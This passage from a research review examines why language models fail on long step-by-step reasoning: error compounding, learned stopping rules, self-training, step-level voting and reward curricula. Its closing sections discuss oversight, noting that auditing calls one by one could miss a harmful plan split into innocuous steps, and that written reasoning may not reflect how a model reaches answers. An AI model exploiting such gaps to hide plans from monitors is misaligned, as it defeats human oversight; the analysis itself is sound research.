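With an error rate ε of 1% per step and a repair rate r of 10%, about 91% of states are correct however long the trace is. Without repair, the chance of being correct after 1,000 steps is about 0.004%. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Liao, 2026) is much more pessimistic. It concludes that a model's advantage over guessing must decay exponentially along a single trace. But the theorem excludes backtracking and assumes that every step destroys a fixed share of the remaining information, so the decay largely follows from its assumptions.

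How often real models recover is less clear. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a small, 1.5-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on competition mathematics. Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each segment of the model's traces was valid, and people checked the quality of the labels. More than 85% of the changes from valid to invalid reasoning came in the first 30% of the trace. The model then usually continued with steps that made sense on their own but relied on the mistake. Wrong traces were much longer than correct ones.

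The extra length probably makes the errors look earlier than they are. If a model goes wrong at segment 20 of a solution that should take 40, but writes 100 segments in total, the error appears 20% of the way through instead of halfway. The early errors may also be bad choices of method, which are planning failures that don't occur in a running sum.

Zhu and colleagues then restarted failed traces from the last valid segment and sampled several new continuations. In more than 20% of cases, at least one reached the correct answer, so in those cases the model could solve the problem and had gone wrong by chance. But the restart removed the mistake from the text, so the result doesn't show that the model could have recovered with the mistake still there. Finding the right place to restart also required a much stronger model. The small model's uncertainty about the next token rose sharply where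 the errors began, which could help locate them without the stronger model.

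## Traces that stop too early or never finish

According to the seventh premise, a trace runs for as long as the instance needs and then stops. Nothing in a language model guarantees this. After each step, the model either starts another step or writes the token that introduces its answer, and it chooses by predicting the next token from patterns learned in training. The model therefore has to learn when to stop, and short training traces may fit a wrong stopping rule as well as the right one.

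### Two stopping rules that agree in training

Take Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor, which repeatedly replaces the larger of two numbers with the remainder after division. It ends when the remainder is 0, and the answer is the last remainder before that. Suppose every training pair happens to need three divisions. A model could learn to stop when the remainder is 0, or it could learn to stop after three divisions:

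| Pair | Remainders | Answer if the model stops at 0 | Answer if it stops after three divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 21 (training) | 9, 3, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 44 and 16 (training) | 12, 4, 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 26 and 16 (new) | 10, 6, 4, 2, 0 | 2 | 6 |

A model that always stops after three divisions gives 6 as the greatest common divisor of 26 and 16. All three divisions are correct, but 6 doesn't divide 26. More varied training only partly fixes this. If the training pairs take between two and five divisions, no fixed count fits them all, but a model could still learn to stop at a remainder of 0 or after five divisions, whichever comes first. It would then stop too early on pairs that need more than five.

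A model that has learned the right rule for when to stop can also apply it unreliably. A small chance of stopping too early after each step adds up over a long trace, just as other step errors do. In Guo and colleagues' puzzles, the model declared success too early in 21% of the failed traces. But early stopping can't explain every failure on long instances, because Anil and colleagues used padding to remove it and their models still failed.

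### Models trained on a single length

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested what models learn when all their training traces have the same length. The tasks apply operations to a string of letters, and the trace gives the string after each operation. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and another moves the first letter to the end. Applied in that order, they turn APPL into NCCY and then CCYN. The researchers trained models of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch, so they knew exactly what the training data contained.

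When trained only on four-letter strings, the model got every four-letter problem completely right, but it got none right with two, three, five or six letters. For the five-letter string IGLLQ, it gave a four-letter answer.

Models also failed when the number of operations changed. One model, trained only on problems that apply the 13-place move twice, was asked to apply it once to AABD. The correct answer was NNOQ. The model wrote four stray letters, then NNOQ, but then applied the move again and answered AABD.

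Models this small may not represent large ones, which have seen traces of many lengths in pretraining, so Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B on problems with two operations. Both models got 100% right on problems with two operations and 0% on problems with one. On problems with three, Llama got 0% and Qwen 0.26%. The effect therefore isn't limited to tiny models, though both are much smaller than frontier models.

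The models were also fine-tuned heavily, on about 3 million examples counting repeats, which may have overwritten what they had already learned about when to stop. Training on a single length doesn't always produce such a rigid rule. Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on three-step traces, and it solved 79% of nine-step problems.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain of thought mostly reproduces patterns from training. They support this with a bound that, like the one by Liang and colleagues, includes a term for the difference between the training and test distributions. If the two distributions share no lengths, the bound allows any error, including zero, so it doesn't predict the failures.

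If every training problem has two operations, the model has no evidence that the number can vary. In the experiments, the model did better on other string lengths when training strings were packed together into longer segments, which exposed it to more varied lengths.

### Logical proofs longer than the median

Tong and colleagues used much more varied data: over 23 million statements of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "if … then". A statement counts as true if it holds for all truth values of its variables. The traces are searches for a proof, written for Lean, a program that checks proofs. They alternate between commands and the resulting proof states, include dead ends and returns to earlier states, and end with a verdict of true or false.

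The researchers fine-tuned some models to write the whole trace and others to give only the verdict. In each of four families of statements, they trained on proofs up to the median length and tested on longer ones. They compared the families by depth, the number of distinct proof states a statement needs, and breadth, the number of distinct statements of a given size. The results below are for Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, except that the pigeonhole results are for the version with 7 billion:

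| Family | Shape | Correct without a trace | Correct with a trace | Traces with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All connectives | Broad, shallow | 79% | 88% | 2% |
| Implications only | Broad, shallow | 35% | 76% | 2% |
| Finding an item in a list | Narrow | 100% | 97% | 3% |
| Pigeonhole statements | Narrow, deepest | 83% | 37% | 49% |

Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models also did better with traces on the broad, shallow families and worse with them on the narrow, deep ones. The difference appeared only on proofs longer than those in training, because models with and without traces were both highly accurate within the trained lengths.

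The pigeonhole family is based on the principle that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. Proofs of these statements can be exponentially long. Tong and colleagues report that using traces loses up to 50 points on this family, and the averages in the table differ by 47.

Much of this loss comes from traces that never finish. Almost half of the pigeonhole traces reached no verdict within the 32,000-token limit. The others were right about 72% of the time. If the unfinished traces had finished with the same accuracy, the gap would have been 11 points instead of 47.

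In one unfinished trace, the model matched the correct proof search for several thousand tokens and then numbered a state 100 instead of 59. It never reached a verdict, although the correct trace ends well within the limit. The traces use these numbers to return to earlier states, so the wrong number may have corrupted the model's record of which branches it still had to try.

Other traces ended too soon. In one, the model had to split an assumption into two cases but instead used a command that works only on a contradiction. It then wrote that the proof was complete and declared a false statement true. The early stop followed from a wrong step, so counting it only as a stopping error would be misleading.

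The gaps also depend on the share of statements that are true. Among the implications, 99% of the training statements were true but only 14% of the test statements were, so models that mostly answered "true" did badly. If true and false statements count equally, the advantage of traces on implications falls from 42 points to between 7.5 and 10.5. On pigeonhole statements, the disadvantage of traces remains above 30 points.

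Tong and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers on a simpler task, deciding whether one symbol leads to another along a chain. The trace lists every symbol in the chain, and the model must then check whether any of them matches the symbol in the question. In a longer list, a single match makes less difference to the average that attention computes. Doubling the model's width doubled the chain length it could learn without a trace, but multiplied that length by only about 1.4 with a trace. A long trace can therefore be a disadvantage even when it is correct and complete.

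On this task, traces that always listed the whole chain generalized to greater distances much better than traces that stopped as soon as the matching symbol appeared. One likely reason is that the complete list has the same length for every question, so the model never has to apply its stopping rule at an unfamiliar length.

### Correct answers after invalid traces

A trace that goes wrong or stops at the wrong point can still end in the right answer, especially if only two answers are possible. Tong and colleagues used Lean to check 100 traces per family from 7-billion-parameter models. On implications, 59 verdicts were right, but only 23 of these followed a trace that passed. On pigeonhole statements, 48 verdicts were right, and 30 of these followed a trace that passed. The models called 37 of the implications true but gave a valid proof for only one. Lean can't certify a verdict of "false"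 in the same way, because that verdict depends on the model having searched everywhere it should.

In a more extreme case, Zhao and colleagues trained models on the 13-place move followed by the shift of the first letter, then tested them on the reverse order. In every test, the models wrote the wrong intermediate string but the right answer, because the two operations give the same result in either order.

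### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known evidence of reasoning that stops too early comes from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on four puzzles of adjustable size: the Tower of Hanoi, Blocksworld, a puzzle about swapping two groups of checkers, and River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under restrictions on who may be together.

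As the puzzles grew, accuracy declined and then collapsed to almost zero. The models' reasoning got longer at first, then shorter near the collapse, most clearly in o3-mini, although the models were mostly far below their output limits. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle didn't help, so finding the method was not the main obstacle. The researchers concluded that the models have a fundamental limit.

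Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the tests instead. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, yet Shojaee and colleagues counted these instances as failures. In general, according to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a puzzle with N pairs and a boat for k people is solvable only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. This mistake doesn't explain the collapse, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, where a solution takes 11 moves.

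Lawsen also points to output limits. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows the full list of moves for at most 12 or 13 discs. But most models collapsed before nine discs, which take 511 moves, or about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen concedes this but argues that the models choose to stop early. He cites an output in which a model wrote that the pattern continues but it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

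This reply matters more to the claim about a fundamental limit than to the repeated-step argument. A model that stops when it could continue still fails the seventh premise. But if it stops out of a habit of keeping answers short, a different prompt or further training might solve the problem. Deliberate shortening can't be the whole explanation, since Shojaee and colleagues also found wrong moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

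Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 discs, instead of the 32,767 moves themselves. They did this very accurately, though he ran only a few trials. The models could evidently write the method as code, but the test doesn't show that they could carry it out step by step.

A trace in *BeyondBench* (2025) combines a wrong move with an early stop. Qwen3-4B, without its reasoning mode, was asked to solve the Tower of Hanoi with seven discs, which takes 127 moves. It made 22 correct moves and then an illegal one, continued with more invalid moves, and declared the puzzle solved at move 63. Six discs take 63 moves, so the model may have used the stopping point of the smaller puzzle, although a single trace can't establish this.

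### Later models on the same puzzles

Utsho and colleagues still found the collapse in the next generation of models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Those models date from 2025, so the results don't show how large a puzzle the frontier models of late 2026 can finish.

*LEAD* (2026) tries to identify which part of the process fails, using the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle with the best strategy in the prompt. The model has to write every state as well as every move, which distinguishes wrong choices of move from wrong updates of the state. In one version, each call gives the model only the current state, and the model returns one move and the next state. An outside program can then repeat the calls until the puzzle is solved, so the model doesn't have to decide when to stop. The program must be able to recognize a finished solution, which is easy for the Tower of Hanoi but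 much harder for an open research question.

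## Reaching longer instances without labelled solutions to them

A model that has learned a task from short instances may fail on long ones. Correct traces for longer instances would probably help, but people often can't supply them. The model can instead solve slightly longer instances and train on its own solutions. A program can also cut a long instance into single steps and have several copies of the model vote on each one. People can also judge the model's work, or train another model to judge it, without solving the problem themselves.

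### Training on the model's own solutions

A model trained on additions of up to 16 digits may get most 17-digit additions right. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) uses this ability to generate training data for longer problems. The researchers train a model on short instances with correct labels, then have it solve instances one size larger without giving it the answers. They add the model's answers to the training data, treating them as correct, then train again and repeat the process at the next size.

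Most of the models were transformers with 14 million parameters, trained from scratch without positional encoding. They reached these sizes:

| Task | Sizes with correct labels | Filter on the model's answers | Size reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, last digit first | Up to 16 digits | None | 100 digits |
| Copying or reversing a string | Up to 10 digits | None | Over 120 digits |
| Addition, normal order | Up to 10 digits | Length | About 70 digits |
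| Multiplication with a trace | Up to 5 × 5 digits | Length and voting | 9 × 9 digits |
| Finding a path through a maze | Up to 9 moves | Voting | About 30 moves |

The last three tasks needed a filter, because without one the models got worse after a few rounds or made little progress. The two filters, length and voting, don't use known correct answers. Wrong answers to larger problems are usually too short, often because the model has left out a digit or a whole step of the trace, so the length filter removes answers much shorter than the longest one in the batch. For voting, the researchers train several models from different random seeds and keep an answer only if all or nearly all of them give it. On products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, single models were right 31% of the time on average, while answers that at least four of five models agreed on were right 93.3% of the time.

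Self-training also depends on writing out the intermediate steps. Models that learned multiplication without them did so badly on larger numbers that they produced almost no correct answers to train on. Models that wrote out the steps could manage slightly larger numbers, which was enough to start self-training.

Someone has to produce larger problems and rank them by difficulty. This is trivial for multiplication, but Lee and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to define difficulty precisely for real-world tasks. Increasing the difficulty too quickly ruins the labels. A faster schedule reached 10 × 10 digits in 19 rounds instead of 41 by adding several sizes at once, but the researchers chose those sizes by measuring accuracy against correct answers. A supervisor without those answers would need some other sign that the model was ready for larger problems.

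### How wrong labels spread

If the model gets a 17-digit addition wrong, its wrong answer becomes a training example for the next model. That model then makes more mistakes on 18-digit additions, and those become training examples too. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche.

To find out how many errors it takes, they planted wrong answers in the training data for last-digit-first addition after 5 or 20 rounds, then ran five more rounds. Accuracy collapsed once the share of wrong answers passed a threshold, which was higher after 20 rounds than after 5. The errors that normally get into the data are the model's own, such as a missing digit or a digit that is off by one. Errors of this kind did more damage than random numbers, probably because a model can learn to drop digits but can't learn a pattern from random answers.

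Further rounds of training didn't correct old mistakes. The model became less accurate on 19-digit additions that it had labelled wrongly. It could still do well on longer numbers, so it seems to have memorized the wrong answers as exceptions. Models that were less than 98% accurate on the next problem size got worse when they trained on more of their own answers, so collecting more of these examples doesn't solve the problem.

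Voting removes mistakes that only one or two of the five models make. If all five learn the same wrong rule from the same short examples, they give the same wrong answer, and it passes the filter.

### Doubling the length of the S5 task

Huang and colleagues give a guarantee that a model tracking one object can handle twice its trained length. The guarantee holds again after each round of self-training because doubling the number of steps at most roughly doubles the share of attention on irrelevant clauses. If that share was small before, the model's most likely output at each step is still correct. These outputs are the labels, and training on them makes the attention precise enough for the next doubling.

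In the experiment, the object could be in any of five places, and a model first trained on correct traces of five steps. It then trained on its own unfiltered traces of 10, 20 and 40 steps. Afterwards it was nearly perfect on problems of up to 160 steps, although nobody had supplied labels for problems longer than five steps.

The theorem covers less than this, because after the initial training the model improves only its search for the right clauses, while its knowledge of the rearrangements stays fixed. The later training also uses only the second step of each long problem, so the theorem doesn't show what happens when a model learns from long traces that contain errors. The experiment used whole traces, but on a task where the step is the same at every length. If longer instances needed a new kind of step, the model would have no correct examples of it to train on.

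### Voting on single steps

Voting can also help when the model is solving a problem, without any further training. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time. If three copies vote on every step, the majority is right with probability

$$0.99^3 + 3 \cdot 0.99^2 \cdot 0.01 \approx 99.97\%$$

By the compounding formula, this lengthens the horizon at 50% success from 69 steps to roughly 2,300. The calculation assumes that the copies make mistakes independently, since voting doesn't help if all three go wrong on the same steps.

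The copies also have to vote at every step. If each wrote a complete 2,300-step trace, practically every trace would contain an error, and a vote on the final answers would come too late to correct the errors.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied this to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Each call gave it the strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move, and it had to return the next move and the new position. A program repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p, and all its wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the winning answer is right with probability

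$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

With p at 99%, the lead required makes an enormous difference:

| Lead k | Error rate per step | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. GPT-4.1 mini made fewer errors than in this example, and the researchers calculated from a sample of steps that a lead of three would be enough. The system then made every move correctly.

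The program also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, against about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding such answers mattered mainly because their errors tended to recur on the same step. When the researchers kept them, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than independent errors would explain. Even with these precautions, one step needed 18 rounds.

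Cutting the task into single moves is essential. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, the total cost would be more than 10,000 times as high according to the formulas, because two answers of that length would almost never be both correct and identical.

The result is good evidence for part of the repeated-step argument. The error rate per move hardly changed as the number of discs grew, so the step stayed reliable on larger instances, and voting corrected the remaining errors. But people wrote the strategy and the format of the state, and the program ran for a known number of moves. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution, not the ability to find a strategy.

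A supervisor could copy some of this without labelling any complete solutions. The votes need no labels, and a sample of labelled steps is enough to choose the lead, provided no important step is much harder than those in the sample.

### Steps the model usually gets wrong

That condition fails on the checkers puzzle in *LEAD*. When every call produced a single step, o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, failed with more than 11 checkers on each side, even though the shortest solution with 13 takes only 195 moves. It was almost never wrong on most steps, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 had similar trouble with 15 on each side.

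More votes can't fix such a step. If the model is right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the right answer wins 23% of votes when winning requires a lead of three, and less than 2% when it requires a lead of ten. If the other 194 steps were perfect, average accuracy across all the steps would still be 99.7%, and a random sample of 50 steps would miss the bad one about three times out of four. The next call receives only the state that won the vote, so nothing later can reveal that it was wrong.

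When the votes on a step disagree, the model gets a little more context. It then writes eight steps at a time, starting some answers from the current state and others from the previous state. Answers that start from the previous state must first reproduce the step already taken. The program counts each answer's version of the disputed step as a vote and accepts a version once it is three votes ahead. With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 checkers on each side.

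Writing ahead may let the model notice that a move leads to a contradiction, but on easy steps it made o4-mini slightly less accurate. GPT-5.2 often got a step wrong at the start of an answer but right in the middle of one, after some correct moves. Correct steps in the context made errors less likely here, while Sinha and colleagues found that errors in the context make further errors more likely. Removing all the earlier steps removes both effects.

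The method doesn't help if the model is wrong consistently enough. With 13 checkers on each side, the program first collects 13 votes and looks ahead only if the votes differ. If the model makes the same mistake 95% of the time, all 13 votes are wrong about half the time, and the program accepts the mistake without looking ahead. The hard steps mostly differed between models, so the researchers suggest combining several models.

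### Judging solutions to harder problems

Checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. In Lee and colleagues' mazes, a program can check a path by confirming that every move uses an existing link, the path ends at the goal, and no point occurs twice. The mazes have no loops, so a path that passes these tests is the shortest.

The researchers tried such checks as a filter for self-training. Checking the moves worked much better than checking only whether the path ended at the goal. The question includes the goal, so a model can easily write it at the end of a path that jumps across a gap. Voting among three models did about as well as the checks, although it used no information about the maze.

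Most tasks have no such program, so people would have to train an evaluator. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) is an early example of this. According to Lee and colleagues, a reward model (a model that scores answers) trained on easier mathematics problems was still useful on harder ones, where its scores could guide reinforcement learning. Harder mathematics problems differ from easier ones in more than length, so this is only indirect evidence about longer traces.

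An evaluator is also a trained model and can fail on long instances for the same reasons as the model it evaluates. If it is given the whole trace, its input grows with the problem. Giving it only one state, the next piece of input and the state that follows keeps its task equally short for problems of any length, although the states may still be unfamiliar.

### Reinforcement learning on mixed lengths

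Reinforcement learning often rewards only the final answer. On a long problem, a model that makes occasional mistakes almost never earns the reward, so it has little to learn from. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can overcome this when the problems have a range of lengths.

Their model can already carry out every single step and has to learn which action in the problem comes next. Let Δ be the probability of the right next state minus the usually tiny probability of any particular unrelated one. For problems of L steps, the training signal is roughly proportional to

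$$\Delta^L (1 - \Delta)$$

The first factor is close to the chance of a completely correct trace, and the second is the room left for improvement. In reality Δ is lower on longer problems, because more actions compete for attention, but using the same value for every length is enough to show the pattern:

| Δ | Signal from 5 steps | Signal from 15 steps | Signal from 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.000015 | About 10⁻¹⁴ |
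| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0086 | 0.0064 |

At first the model learns almost entirely from the shortest problems. As it improves, it begins to learn from the 15-step problems, and then from the 45-step ones. The researchers call this an implicit curriculum because nobody has to arrange the problems in order. If the lengths are too far apart, the model nearly solves the short problems, and has little left to learn from them, before it can learn from the long ones. Training then stalls for a long time, after which performance may suddenly jump.

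In a small experiment, a model trained only on 5-step problems learned them, while models trained only on 15-step or 45-step problems made almost no progress. A mixture of 5-, 15- and 45-step problems let the model advance from one length to the next. With a mixture of 5- and 35-step problems, success on the 35-step problems stayed near zero.

Multiplication showed the same pattern in real language models. After 1,000 updates on five-digit problems alone, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct got no five-digit products right. Models trained on sizes that were close together, such as every size from three to nine digits, learned the sizes one after another. With wider gaps, such as three, six and nine digits, accuracy on the largest size stayed at zero.

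The reward doesn't need labels on the steps, but it does require the correct final answer at every length. It therefore suits problems whose answers people can check easily, such as products, but doesn't help a supervisor who can't judge the long instances at all. Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on a single size between four and six digits, also improved on numbers of up to nine digits without being given answers at those longer lengths, but its accuracy dropped sharply on much longer numbers.

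The theory also assumes that a wrong trace almost never reaches the right final state. This is reasonable when there are many possible states, but in parity a wrong trace ends on the right bit about half the time, so rewarding the final answer would often reward wrong steps. Labelling the steps avoids this. Huang and colleagues prove that step labels also let the model learn at lengths where final answers alone give almost no signal.

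### What a supervisor learns from correct steps

Every step of a solution can be correct even though the solution never reaches the answer. In a maze, for example, each move can follow a real link into the wrong branch. A supervisor can catch that by checking where the path ends. In the Tower of Hanoi tests, a supervisor could check each move against the strategy in the prompt, which left only one right move at each step. Neither check is usually possible in research projects. A supervisor may be able to confirm that a model ran an experiment properly without knowing whether it was the right experiment to run.

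Meyerson and colleagues mostly leave the choice of steps to future work. In a preliminary test on multiplying large numbers, they also had models vote on how to split the problem, and they call the results promising. But a vote shows only which split the models choose most often. Meyerson and colleagues also argue that very small steps would make AI systems safer, because people could restrict and audit each call. A call given only a few discs has little opportunity to do harm, but someone who audits calls one at a time could miss a harmful plan made of steps that each look harmless.

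A supervisor also learns little about the answer from checking the steps if the answer doesn't depend on them. Zhao and colleagues and Tong and colleagues both found that models can give correct answers after invalid traces, which is some evidence that answers sometimes don't depend on the steps. Luck explains some of these correct answers, but it can hardly explain those of a model that is right every time.

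Other experiments show that later steps do depend on what the model has written. When Serval altered a number, his model kept counting from the altered number. In Amiri and colleagues' parity tests, dots were a poor substitute for written states.

How much a model relies on its written steps probably depends on the length of the problem. On a short instance, it can often find the answer in one pass without relying on the steps it writes. On a long S5 instance it very likely can't, so it has to use the steps in some way. Tests on short instances may therefore make the written steps look less important than they are on long ones. Even on long instances, the model may not use the words in the way people understand them.

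Splitting a task into separate calls removes much of the doubt, because each call receives only the written state and no hidden results from earlier calls. The model may still choose a move for reasons that its text doesn't mention. In an ordinary trace, a supervisor can change one written state, as Serval did, and see whether the later steps follow from the new value. If they don't, checking the original steps is a poor way to check the answer.
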